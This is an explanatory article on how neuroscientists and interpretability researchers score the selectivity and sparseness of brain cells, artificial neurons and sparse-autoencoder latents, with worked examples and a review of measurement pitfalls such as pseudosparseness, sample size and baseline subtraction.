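# Measuring the Selectivity of Model Features with Tools from Sensory Neuroscience

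## What selectivity means and how it is scored

In neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks, selectivity is how unevenly a unit responds across a set of stimuli. The unit may be a brain cell, an artificial neuron or any other component whose response a researcher can measure, and the stimuli may be pictures, sounds, odors or texts. A brain cell is selective on a set of photographs if it fires for faces and stays quiet for houses. A component of a language model is selective on a set of texts if it becomes active on French but not on English or German. Sensory neuroscientists have made such claims for decades and have several numerical scores to support them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs, make similar claims about the parts of their models and have borrowed some of the scores.

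Some selectivity scores measure how concentrated a unit's responses are, regardless of what the stimuli show. Others compare responses across categories that the researcher has named. Two scores can rank the same pair of units in opposite order, so calling a unit highly selective means little unless the reader knows which score and which stimuli were used.

### The response table

Nearly all the scores start from a table of responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. A column shows how one unit responds to all the stimuli, and lifetime sparseness measures how far those responses concentrate on a few stimuli. A row shows how all the units respond to one stimulus, and population sparseness measures how far the response concentrates on a few units. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* calls lifetime sparseness "single-neuron selectivity", and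 *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* calls it "temporal sparseness".

Reading the table by rows can support different conclusions from reading it by columns. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, described a table of responses to 1,084 pictures from 674 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. This area is the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Earlier work on single cells there, which amounts to reading columns, had found that they responded to moderately complex visual features and not to whole categories of object. Tanaka's group read the new table by rows and found that two pictures from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns across the 674 cells. A population can therefore carry information about a category even if no single cell in it is a detector for that category.

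### What goes into the table

Brain cells signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. The response is usually measured as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second in a window after the stimulus, averaged over repeated presentations. In *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, Suzuki and Tanaka (2011) used the window from 80 to 580 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Other laboratories instead film a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active. A row can also be a slice of time rather than a separate stimulus. In *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, Bale, Ince and colleagues (2015) moved a rat's whisker continuously and treated each 10-millisecond slice of the response as its own row.

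An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called its activation, corresponds to the firing rate. The same input always gives the same activation, so researchers don't need to average over repeated presentations, but they still have to decide whether and how to combine the activations from a single image or text. Many image networks apply the same unit at every position in the picture, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, averaged over all positions to get one number per image. A neuron in a language model produces an activation for every token (a word or fragment of a word). Researchers can keep the tokens as separate rows or reduce each text to its mean or maximum activation, and the resulting tables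 differ.

Single artificial neurons are often hard to label. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, by giving each property a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. Its encoder takes the list of neuron activations, x, multiplies it by learned weights, adds learned offsets and sets negative results to zero. This yields one number, f, for each component in a large dictionary; the components are called latents. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list as a sum:

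x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the first latent's direction, f₁ is how active that latent is on this input, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty that grows with the total activation of the latents, so it favors rebuilding each list from only a few latents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of a 512-neuron layer, using 8 billion data points.

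Researchers call the components "features". It is safer to call the component a latent and to keep "feature" for the property of the input that researchers think the latent represents, since they may be wrong about that property. The training penalty favors few active latents per input, so it applies to the rows of the response table. It does not require the inputs that activate a given latent to have anything in common. Researchers have to measure the latent's column to find out whether they do.

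### Scores that need no categories

Suppose that three units respond to five pictures as follows. The numbers are invented, and each unit's responses average 2.

| Stimulus | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | S along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's face | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.34 |
| Dog's face | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Clock | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Hand | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Chair | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a down the column** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.435 | |
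| **S down the column** | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | |

The quantity a is the Treves-Rolls ratio, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. It is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

a = (mean r)² / mean(r²)

Unit C's mean response is 2, and the square of that is 4. Its squared responses are 36, 9, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 9.2, so a is 4/9.2, or 0.435. The measure ranges from 1/n, for a unit that responds to only one of n stimuli, to 1, for a unit that responds equally to all of them. *Creative destruction*, a simulation of activity on a map of brain connections, gives this range.

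For a unit that is either fully on or fully off, the ratio a is the fraction of stimuli that turn it on. For a unit with graded responses, a is a kind of effective fraction, in which weak responses count for less than strong ones. Unit C is active on three of the five pictures, a firing density of 0.6, but its a is lower because its response to the clock is so weak. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* lists several advantages of the ratio, including that it suits both on-off and graded units and that it requires no assumptions about the shape of the response distribution.

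Many researchers prefer a score that rises with selectivity and always runs from 0 to 1. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, use the version they credit to Vinje and Gallant:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

The numerator reverses the scale so that higher values mean greater selectivity, and the denominator is the largest value that 1 − a can reach with n stimuli. For unit C, 1 − a is 0.565, the largest possible value is 0.8, and S is 0.71. The same formula gives population sparseness when r runs along a row and n is the number of units. In the example, the responses to the hand and the chair each have the maximum population sparseness of 1, although the only active unit is B, which has no selectivity. The next section covers how the two measures relate and how each is biased in small samples.

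S does not depend on which stimuli evoke the responses. If unit C gave its 6 to the chair and its 3 to the hand, S would still be 0.71, so a high value shows that a unit prefers some stimuli but not which ones. Doubling all the responses doesn't change S either, but adding a constant does. Adding 2 to each of unit C's responses, as if the cell fired a little all the time, lowers S from 0.71 to 0.31, even though the differences between stimuli stay the same. Subtracting a cell's spontaneous firing therefore affects the score. Suzuki and Tanaka subtracted it for two of their measures of sharpness but not when they computed a. Subtraction can also produce negative responses, for which neither a nor S has a clear meaning. For a unit that never responds, a is zero divided by zero. Layton and Steinmetz (2024) left such units out when they applied S to artificial networks in *Accuracy optimized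 neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*.

A high sparseness score means high selectivity in some papers and low selectivity in others. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* (Le-Jahns, Sireci and colleagues, 2026) reports lifetime sparseness for cells in the mouse olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, and a value near 1 means a highly selective cell. *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition* (Wienisch and Murthy, 2016) also reports lifetime sparseness for cells in the mouse olfactory bulb, but there a value near 1 means a cell that responds to all odors about equally. Suzuki and Tanaka use "sparseness" for a itself, which runs from 1.0 down to 0.11 for their nine stimuli, with smaller values meaning sharper selectivity. Other papers report 1 − a without the correction for n, including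 Bale and colleagues, who point out that their score approaches 1 only when there are many time bins. Unit C therefore has a "sparseness" of 0.43, 0.57 or 0.71, depending on the paper. A more specific name doesn't always identify the formula, since *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* attaches Vinje and Gallant's name to the uncorrected version. The reader has to find the formula, or at least the sentence that explains what a value near 1 means.

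Excess kurtosis answers a slightly different question: how much of the spread in a unit's responses comes from rare, extreme values? It is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average response, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation s, less 3:

k = mean((r − mean r)⁴) / s⁴ − 3

The 3 is the kurtosis of a normal distribution, so a positive score indicates heavier tails than normal. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding*, which models the visual cortex with an artificial network, applies the formula down the columns for selectivity and across the rows for sparseness. Adding a constant background to the responses changes S but not kurtosis. However, kurtosis has no fixed maximum. Unit A, which is as selective as possible, scores only 0.25 with five stimuli, while a unit that responded to only one of a hundred stimuli would score about 95. Unit C scores −0.86. The score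 is undefined for unit B because its responses are all the same.

Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish extreme high responses from extreme low ones. A unit that responded with 10 to four of the pictures and 0 to the fifth would have the same kurtosis as unit A, although S would drop from 1 to 0.25. Skewness, which uses third powers instead of fourth powers, distinguishes the two cases. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses skewness to score lifetime sparseness for cells in the monkey's visual cortex.

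The simplest score is a count of effective stimuli. Suzuki and Tanaka counted the pictures that evoked more than half of a cell's maximum response. They used this count alongside a and kurtosis to test whether months of training on fine distinctions had sharpened the cells' preferences. None of the three measures differed significantly between 157 cells recorded during the fine training and 150 recorded when the monkeys were making only coarse distinctions, which is a stronger negative result than any one measure could have given.

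In other data, the count and S give opposite results. Reilly and colleagues recorded from 46 cells in the auditory cortex of mice while playing them 519 mouse calls and artificial reconstructions of the same calls. By S, the cells were slightly more selective among the natural calls, with a median of 0.43 compared with 0.40 for the reconstructions. But a median of 17 natural calls evoked a strong response, compared with 10 reconstructions, which by itself would suggest that the cells were less selective among the natural calls. The cutoff for a strong response explains part of this difference. It was half of the cell's largest response to either kind of sound, so a general weakening of the responses to reconstructions would lower their count without changing S. With the cutoff at a quarter of the maximum, the medians were 79 natural calls and 81 reconstructions, and the difference was no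 longer significant.

All of these scores depend on the stimulus set as well as the unit, so one group of cells can be more selective than another on one set and less selective on a different set. Le-Jahns and colleagues compared olfactory bulb cells that project to the anterior olfactory nucleus with cells that project to the anterior piriform cortex. The cells that project to the piriform cortex had higher lifetime sparseness across a panel of eight odors, but lower lifetime sparseness across seven concentrations of an odor. Both differences were significant (p = 0.002 in each case).

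### Scores that need categories

Most claims of specialization name a category, such as a face cell, a French neuron, or a latent for deception. S contains no information about categories, so it cannot test these claims, but several other scores can.

The selectivity index compares two averages:

selectivity index = (mean response to the category − mean response to the rest) / (sum of the two means)

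The index is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the average response outside the category is zero. A value of 1/3 means that the unit responds twice as strongly to the category as to the rest. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* used 50 faces and 50 other objects, and took 1/3 as the threshold for calling an artificial unit face-selective. Negative responses make the formula unreliable because the denominator can shrink to zero, so the paper sets the index to 1 or −1 when one of the averages falls below the baseline.

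Morcos and colleagues introduced a version of the index for many categories to the study of artificial networks. They find the class of images with the highest mean response and compare that mean with the mean response over all the other classes. They point out that the index misses units with a little information about every class, which would get low scores. Because the best class is chosen after looking at the responses, the index is also above zero for a unit whose responses are pure noise.

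The index uses averages only, and so ignores how much the responses vary within each group. The score called d-prime (written d′) puts that variation in the denominator:

d′ = (mean response to the category − mean response to the rest) / √(average of the two variances)

d′ measures how well the responses separate the two groups, in units of their typical spread. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* computes the variances across stimuli, after averaging over repeated presentations, so its d′ reflects differences among the pictures and not the cell's unreliability from one trial to the next. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses a peak d′ of at least 0.2 to select its face cells and also reports a selectivity index.

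Precision and recall come from the evaluation of classifiers and require a threshold above which a unit counts as active. Precision is the share of the unit's activations that fall on the named category. Recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of cases of the category on which the unit is active. Neither depends on how far a response exceeds the threshold. Precision depends on how common the category is in the test set. A unit that is active on every face and on 1 percent of other pictures has a precision of 99 percent if half the pictures are faces, and of 9 percent if one in a thousand is. Its recall is 100 percent in both cases. This matters a good deal for SAE latents, because they are tested on millions of tokens of ordinary text, in which most categories are rare.

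A category count measures only how many categories activate the unit. The count determines the unit's label, such as "specific" for one category, "partly shared" for several and "universal" for all of them.

Unit C shows how far these scores can diverge. Its responses were 6 to the woman's face, 3 to the dog's face, 1 to the clock, and 0 to the hand and the chair. A researcher could reasonably sort those pictures in several ways. In the scores below, any response above zero counts as active.

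| Named category | S | Selectivity index | d′ | Precision | Recall | Categories that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's face, with each picture a category of its own | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | 0.33 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Faces (woman, dog), against the rest | 0.71 | 0.86 | 3.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Human body parts (woman's face, hand), against the rest | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |
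| Round things (both faces, clock), against the rest | 0.71 | 1 | 2.29 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

In the top row, S and the selectivity index agree to two decimal places by coincidence, and they differ once the pictures form larger groups. S stays at 0.71 because the responses are the same in every row, while the selectivity index ranges from 0.38 to 1 depending on the grouping. Unit C exceeds the threshold of 1/3 even when it is scored as a detector of human body parts, a description that fits it badly.

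The index and d′ also give different best descriptions of unit C. By the index, it is a perfect detector of round things and a slightly worse detector of faces. By d′, it is clearly better at detecting faces. The index reaches its maximum when the average response outside the category is zero, even if some responses inside it are weak. The clock's response of 1 therefore doesn't lower the index for round things, but it does lower d′ by widening the spread of responses within the category. Precision and recall lead to the same description as the index because they count a response of 1 as much as a response of 6.

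The category count changes most of all. With five categories, unit C is "partly shared". With two, it is "universal" if the categories are faces and everything else, but "specific" if they are round things and everything else, even though the unit itself is unchanged. The count also depends on the threshold, and neuroscientists have the same problem when they count effective stimuli. Le-Jahns and colleagues counted an odor as effective if it changed a cell's fluorescence by more than two standard deviations of the signal before the odor arrived, while other laboratories, as above, use a fraction of the cell's own maximum. Suppose the five pictures are again five categories. If a category must evoke more than half of unit C's maximum response, only the woman's face qualifies and the unit is "specific". If exactly half is enough, the dog's face also qualifies and the unit is "partly shared".

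## Visual cortex: when sparse cells do not make a sparse population

According to theories of sparse coding, the visual cortex represents each image with strong activity in only a few of its cells, and so uses few spikes. This is a claim about population sparseness, which is measured across each row of the response table. For decades, however, most experimenters recorded one cell at a time, so they measured lifetime sparseness, down each column, and inferred population sparseness from it.

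### From columns to rows

For cells that are either on or off, the inference holds on average. If the cells of an area respond to an average of 2 percent of a set of images, then the images activate an average of 2 percent of the cells, because both figures are the number of active entries in the table divided by the total number of entries. But only the averages have to agree. The active entries could lie mostly in a few rows, so that a few images activate most of the cells, or in a few columns, so that the same few cells respond to every image.

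Real cells give graded responses, and some fire much faster than others, so even average lifetime sparseness and average population sparseness can differ. *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli* (Lehky, Kiani and colleagues, 2011) gives an extreme example in which 99 cells fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one cell fires at 100. None of the cells is selective, so each has a lifetime S of 0. Yet every stimulus produces one large response and 99 small ones, which gives a population kurtosis of 95 and a population S of 0.41. Conversely, if 100 cells all respond equally to one picture and no others, each has the maximum lifetime sparseness, but the population sparseness for that picture is 0.

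Early work often treated the two measures as interchangeable. Lehky and colleagues credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that they are different. Willmore and Tolhurst scored several model codes inspired by biology and found no correlation between a code's lifetime kurtosis and its population sparseness. Three measures of population sparseness (kurtosis, the Treves-Rolls ratio and the share of inactive units) agreed closely, so the choice of formula does not explain the result. Gabor-like codes have units that respond to small patches of stripes, much as many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) do. These codes have high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness, although many researchers had assumed that they were population-sparse too.

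Principal components, the patterns that account for as much of the variation among images as possible, had the highest population sparseness. This is probably because the first few components account for most of the variation in natural images, so the same few units respond most strongly to nearly every image. Such a population is sparse by the formula, but sparse-coding theorists meant a code in which different images activate different small sets of units.

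Three assumptions were common in this literature: that a code with high lifetime sparseness needs few spikes, that such a code is also population-sparse, and that the brain's codes maximize lifetime sparseness. The first is false because doubling every response of a cell doubles its spikes but leaves S unchanged. The examples above contradict the second. If the third were true of the visual system, one would expect lifetime sparseness to rise from V1 through the later areas V2 and V4, but experiments show no such rise in macaques viewing natural images. Firing rates during a demanding visual task are also higher than theoretical estimates of what the brain's energy supply allows.

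An exponential distribution fits the responses well in all three areas, with many weak responses and progressively fewer strong ones. The ratio a is 0.5 for an exponential distribution, so S is also about 0.5 on a large stimulus set. This distribution fits a different principle, in which cells transmit as much information as they can for a given average firing rate.

The comparison of V1 and V4 gives a similar result on a much larger stimulus set. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* trained artificial networks to predict the responses of individual macaque cells, then used them to predict responses to 1.2 million images. The skewness of these predicted responses, used as the measure of lifetime sparseness, had similar distributions in 443 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells. Both areas contained a continuum from very sparse cells to cells that respond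 to most images. These scores depend on the quality of the predictions. Across cells, predicted skewness correlated with recorded skewness at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, which is good enough to compare areas but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one cell.

*No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser) found that both lifetime and population sparseness fell as young ferrets gained visual experience, and that both rose in rats under anesthesia. Neither result would be expected if the cortex were working to make its responses sparser. But Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that falling sparseness does not rule out sparse coding. They trained a model network on natural images, starting it with either high or low firing thresholds and inhibition. Sparseness fell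 in the network that started with high values and rose in the one that started with low values, and both ended at similar levels with similar preferred patterns. The direction of change in sparseness therefore depends on where a network starts as well as on what it is optimized for.

### Cells and populations in the inferotemporal cortex

Lehky and colleagues compared the rows and columns of one large response table directly. They recorded 674 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys and used the 806 photographs that every cell had been tested on, each shown about ten times for 105 milliseconds. The mean kurtosis was 3.50 for single cells and 12.51 for the population's responses to single images. The medians show the same order on all four scores that they tried:

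| Median score | Single cells | Population | Population, after dividing each cell's responses by their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| S | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Score based on entropy | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Score comparing the mean response with the largest | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last column controls for the problem of the 99 slow cells and one fast cell by dividing each cell's responses by their mean, which gives all cells the same average rate. The population scores remain above the single-cell scores, but the gap depends heavily on the measure. Median kurtosis is still more than four times as high for the population as for single cells, while the gap in S shrinks to 0.07.

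In *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*, Franco and colleagues (2007) had concluded instead that the two measures are equal in this area. Such a system is called ergodic, meaning that the distribution of one cell's responses over many stimuli matches the distribution of many cells' responses to one stimulus. Lehky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to sample size, because the earlier study had only 44 cells and 20 stimuli, and the gap between the measures in their own data narrowed as they discarded cells and images. The scoring method probably contributed as well. Franco's group scaled every cell to the same mean rate and then used the Treves-Rolls ratio. Scored this way, even the large data set shows only a small difference.

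If all cells had the same distribution of responses, the two measures would be equal, so a difference means the cells differ in some way. Lehky and colleagues tried to find out how. Removing the 10 percent of cells with the highest lifetime selectivity had little effect on population sparseness, but removing the 10 percent with the widest range of firing rates lowered it sharply. When they divided each cell's responses by that cell's standard deviation, which gives all cells the same range, population kurtosis fell below the single-cell value.

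The high population sparseness in this data set therefore comes mostly from a minority of cells whose firing rates vary widely, and much less from highly selective cells. Lehky and colleagues regard this as a real property of the neural code. If biology limits how selective a cell can be, a mixture of wide and narrow firing-rate ranges may make the population sparser than its individual cells.

They also inferred that each cell responds to a fairly simple feature, likely to appear in a modest set of photographs, and that the population covers a very large number of such features. Their evidence was that strong responses were rarer and more extreme across cells than across images.

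*Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* tests the argument in reverse. Its main simulation had 10,000 cells and 2,000 images, and each cell responded to a random selection of at most 100 or 200 images. Population sparseness exceeded single-cell selectivity in most conditions, as the interpretation predicts. But a simulation in the original paper gave the same result using cells with unequal response distributions and no features. The simulations show that many simple features are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they are the only explanation.

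Kurtosis also varied widely in the simulations, because it rises steeply when a unit responds to very few stimuli. For an on-off unit that responds to a fraction p of the stimuli, excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. A unit that responds to 100 of 2,000 images has an excess kurtosis of 15, and a unit that responds to one of them has 1,995. Their S values are 0.95 and 1. Average kurtosis can therefore depend almost entirely on the few most selective units in the sample. The monkey data show a milder form of this problem. Dividing each cell's responses by their mean lowered the median population kurtosis from 9.61 to 7.98 but raised the mean from 12.51 to 17.35, so the means alone would suggest that the correction had made the population sparser.

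### Pseudosparseness

A population can have a high sparseness score either because each image activates a different small group of cells or because the same small group dominates the response to every image. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call the second case pseudosparseness. To measure it, they list every cell's response to each stimulus, correlate the lists for each pair of stimuli, and average the correlations over all pairs. The result is near 0 if different stimuli activate unrelated sets of cells and 1 if every stimulus produces the same pattern.

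They illustrate the problem with two model populations of 100 cells and 10,000 stimuli. In both, the responses to any one stimulus follow the same skewed distribution, with many weak responses and a few strong ones. In one population, these responses are randomly reassigned among the cells for each new stimulus. In the other, every cell gives the same response to all the stimuli. Population sparseness depends only on the distribution of responses to a single stimulus, so both populations have the same kurtosis, 1.705. The average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli is 0 when the responses are reassigned and 1 when they are fixed. With fixed responses, nobody could tell from the cells which stimulus was present. Measuring each cell's responses across stimuli does reveal the difference, since a cell with a fixed response has a lifetime S of 0.

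Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno then reanalyzed 12 sets of recordings from seven visually responsive areas of the macaque cortex. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey's V1 it was 0.78 for both natural images and gratings, which are simple patterns of stripes. Some cells fired more than others on average, and this hardly depended on the type of picture. Across the 66 cells, the average responses to gratings and to natural images correlated at 0.987.

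The likely cause is unequal spontaneous firing. The same paper models a population of cells with overlapping preferences, each with its own background rate. With a realistic spread of background rates, the correlation was 0.737. It fell to 0.328 when all the cells had the same background rate. The average background rate made little difference. The correlation fell below 0.328 when the stimuli also covered the cells' preferences more fully. A narrow stimulus set therefore also produces pseudosparseness, because cells whose preferred stimuli are missing stay quiet throughout. The highest values in the recordings, 0.97 and 0.98, came from tests with only eight shapes.

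Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno argue that a highly correlated population carries much less information than a truly sparse one. A comparison between two brain areas supports them, since each area had the lower correlation for the property it is thought to represent. For shapes, the correlation was 0.82 in the inferotemporal cortex and 0.98 in the lateral intraparietal area, which is more involved in processing location. For locations, it was 0.94 in the inferotemporal cortex and 0.59 in the lateral intraparietal area.

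But the index isn't a direct measure of information. Adding a different constant to each cell's responses raises the correlation between rows without changing the difference between any two rows. If the added firing brought no extra noise, a downstream cell could distinguish the stimuli as well as before. A correlation of 0.78 shows that most of the pattern is common to all the stimuli, but the remaining part may still be large enough to use.

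Some populations do seem to divide activity among their cells. Weliky, Fiser and colleagues (2003) recorded from the surface of the ferret's visual cortex while the animals viewed natural scenes. They found high lifetime sparseness, high population sparseness and high dispersal, meaning that activity was spread widely over the cells.

Researchers have to check for pseudosparseness before they normalize the data. In a matrix with one row per image and one column per cell, subtracting each cell's mean response makes every column sum to zero. Adding the rows together then gives a vector of zeros, so if the rows have similar spreads, the average correlation between them must be close to −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of images. With 540 images that is −0.002, however the cells encode the images. Dividing each cell's responses by their mean has a similar effect, so a correlation near zero in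 normalized data is not evidence of true sparseness. The same check is useful outside the brain, for instance when a few latents in a sparse autoencoder are active on almost every token.

### The number of cells and the choice of stimuli

Kurtosis also depends strongly on how many cells the researcher records. In the V1 data, population kurtosis for natural images was 3.04 with 66 cells but −0.59 with ten. The ten cells came from separate recording sessions, to imitate a single-electrode experiment. Random groups of ten cells recorded together gave closely matching scores, so the drop came from the smaller sample and not from the separate sessions. Rare, strong responses determine the score, and a sample of ten cells usually misses them.

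Kurtosis is highest when only one cell responds, and this maximum is also lower in small samples, at 5.1 for ten cells and 61 for 66. The pseudosparseness index is much less sensitive to sample size, and is 0.73 for the ten cells.

Drawing random subsets from the larger population allows two populations to be compared at equal size. Lehky and colleagues applied this method to their inferotemporal data, varying the number of images and the number of cells and drawing 10,000 subsets at each size. Single-cell kurtosis rose with the number of images, and population kurtosis rose more steeply with the number of cells. Neither had leveled off at the full size of the data set, so the population kurtosis of 12.51 describes the 674 recorded cells, not the inferotemporal cortex as a whole.

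S has a fixed maximum, but the researcher can still move it by choosing the stimuli. Let R be the sum of a unit's responses to n stimuli and Q the sum of their squares. The Treves-Rolls ratio is then

a = (R/n)² / (Q/n) = R² / (nQ)

Adding m stimuli that evoke no response leaves R and Q as they were and changes only the count:

a′ = R² / ((n + m)Q) = a × n/(n + m)

Unit C from the previous section had responses of 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so R is 10, Q is 46 and a is 0.435. Adding five stimuli that evoke no response halves a to 0.217 and raises S from 0.71 to 0.87.

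| Stimuli shown to unit C | n | a | S | n × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three that evoke a response | 3 | 0.725 | 0.41 | 2.17 |
| The original five | 5 | 0.435 | 0.71 | 2.17 |
| With five more silent stimuli | 10 | 0.217 | 0.87 | 2.17 |
| With 95 more silent stimuli | 100 | 0.022 | 0.99 | 2.17 |

Every row of the table describes the same unit, but a researcher could call it weakly selective or almost perfectly selective, depending on how many irrelevant pictures the test included. The same algebra applies to population sparseness, with silent cells in place of stimuli that evoke no response. An electrode detects a cell only when it fires, so recordings tend to miss silent cells and underestimate population sparseness. Lehky and colleagues acknowledge this for their own sample, though they expect silent cells to be few.

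The last column shows a possible correction, the product n × a. It equals R²/Q, which does not depend on the number of silent stimuli, and can be read as the effective number of stimuli that drive the unit, about two in this case. With this correction, adding blank trials or irrelevant images does not raise the score. The product still changes if the new stimuli evoke responses, so it does not make two arbitrary stimulus sets comparable.

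With real cells, moderate changes to the image set can have a small effect. Lehky and colleagues added 100 images' worth of data to their data from 806 images, drawing on either the most or the least effective quarter of the images. Mean single-cell kurtosis fell from 3.50 to 2.47 with the effective images and rose to 3.65 with the ineffective ones. Population kurtosis stayed between 12.09 and 12.73, so it remained well above single-cell kurtosis in both cases.

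The ranking of cells may also be more stable than their scores. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, tested inferotemporal cells on distinct shapes and on gradual variations of those shapes. Cells that responded to fewer shapes were more sharply tuned to changes in size, position and orientation, and in a subset of cells selectivity for shape correlated with selectivity for texture. Each of these cells seems to have a general tendency toward sharp or broad tuning. This does not hold everywhere, since the ranking of the olfactory cells in the previous section reversed between a panel of odors and a series of concentrations.

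Sparseness depends on the size of a picture as well as its content. In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant stimulated the region around the small part of the visual field that drives a V1 cell directly. This made individual cells more selective and the population response sparser, and it strongly reduced the correlation between pairs of cells. A score measured with small patches may therefore underestimate sparseness during ordinary vision.

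### Noise, thresholds, baseline and gain

Random variation in firing can make an unselective cell look selective. Suppose a cell fires an average of 2 spikes in the measurement window for every picture, and the variance of its spike count equals the mean, as in a Poisson process. Its true S is 0. But with one presentation per picture, the average squared response is 4 + 2 = 6, so a is 4/6 and S is about 0.33 on a large set. Averaging over ten presentations reduces the variance to 0.2 and S to about 0.05. The effect is much larger for cells that fire rarely. With an average of 0.2 spikes, an unselective cell has an S of about 0.83 from single presentations and 0.33 after averaging over ten.

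One correction is to split the presentations in half. For each picture, the researcher multiplies the average response in one half by the average in the other, then uses the mean of these products in place of the mean squared response. Noise that is independent between the halves cancels out on average. How much the correction matters depends on the data and the score. In the simulated population of Lehky and colleagues, for example, adding Poisson noise had very little effect on kurtosis.

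Using few repeats also creates false zeros. Lehky and colleagues counted spikes in a window of 140 milliseconds, so a single spike in ten presentations corresponds to a rate of 0.7 spikes per second. They could not distinguish any lower rate from silence. They left the zeros out when fitting curves to the response distributions. This kept false zeros from distorting the low end of the curves, but it also discarded real silence. Longer windows and more presentations are better where the experiment allows them.

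The share of inactive units is an intuitive measure of population sparseness, but Zylberberg and DeWeese note that it rises with the threshold for counting a unit as active. Researchers can set the threshold in advance based on the noise level, or report results for a range of thresholds.

A common threshold, half of each cell's largest response, makes the result depend on the number of stimuli. A larger set is more likely to include an exceptionally strong response, which raises the threshold. For a cell with exponentially distributed responses, about 7.5 percent of the stimuli exceed half the expected maximum in a set of 100, but only 1.6 percent do in a set of 2,250. S is about 0.5 in both cases. Drawing subsets of equal size corrects for this too. Noise adds to the bias, because the largest of many noisy averages is usually an overestimate. Researchers can avoid this by finding the maximum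 in some presentations and counting responses in the others.

Subtracting the baseline can nearly double a score. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, tested cells in the monkey's temporal visual cortex on 68 pictures. The average a was 0.65 for the full firing rates and 0.33 after they subtracted spontaneous firing, which corresponds to a rise in S from 0.36 to 0.68. Both figures are legitimate, because other cells receive the full rate, while the difference from baseline shows how much the picture changed the cell's firing.

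The negative values that this subtraction can produce are not rare. Of the 659 inferotemporal cells for which Lehky and colleagues had spontaneous rates, 78 gave large inhibitory responses more often than large excitatory ones. Setting negative values to zero would hide part of a cell's tuning. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, cells with higher baseline firing tended to have less sparse responses, and many of them were excited by one kind of visual feature and suppressed by another. A low sparseness score for such a cell reflects graded responses in both directions, not a lack of selectivity. Kurtosis and skewness can handle negative values, but reporting the baseline and examining suppression separately is safer.

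Unequal gain, meaning that some cells respond more strongly than others to all images, affects the population scores but not the lifetime scores. Dividing each cell's responses by its own constant therefore changes only the population scores. The constant can be the cell's mean, standard deviation or maximum, and the inferotemporal results show that this choice can determine whether the population is sparser than its cells. Normalized responses are better for asking whether different images activate different cells, and raw responses are better for asking how activity is distributed among the cells that send signals onward. If the results differ, both belong in the report of the experiment.

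### Very sparse responses in V1

The strongest evidence for a sparse population in the primate visual cortex comes from a method that avoids several of these problems. In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues used a microscope to film a fluorescent calcium indicator in nearly all the cells of a small patch of V1 in two awake macaques. They showed the monkeys 2,250 patches of natural scenes, three times each, and analyzed 1,225 cells in one animal and 982 in the other. An average image drove only 0.49 percent of the cells (about six) above half their own maximum response in the first monkey, and 0.42 percent (about four) in the second.

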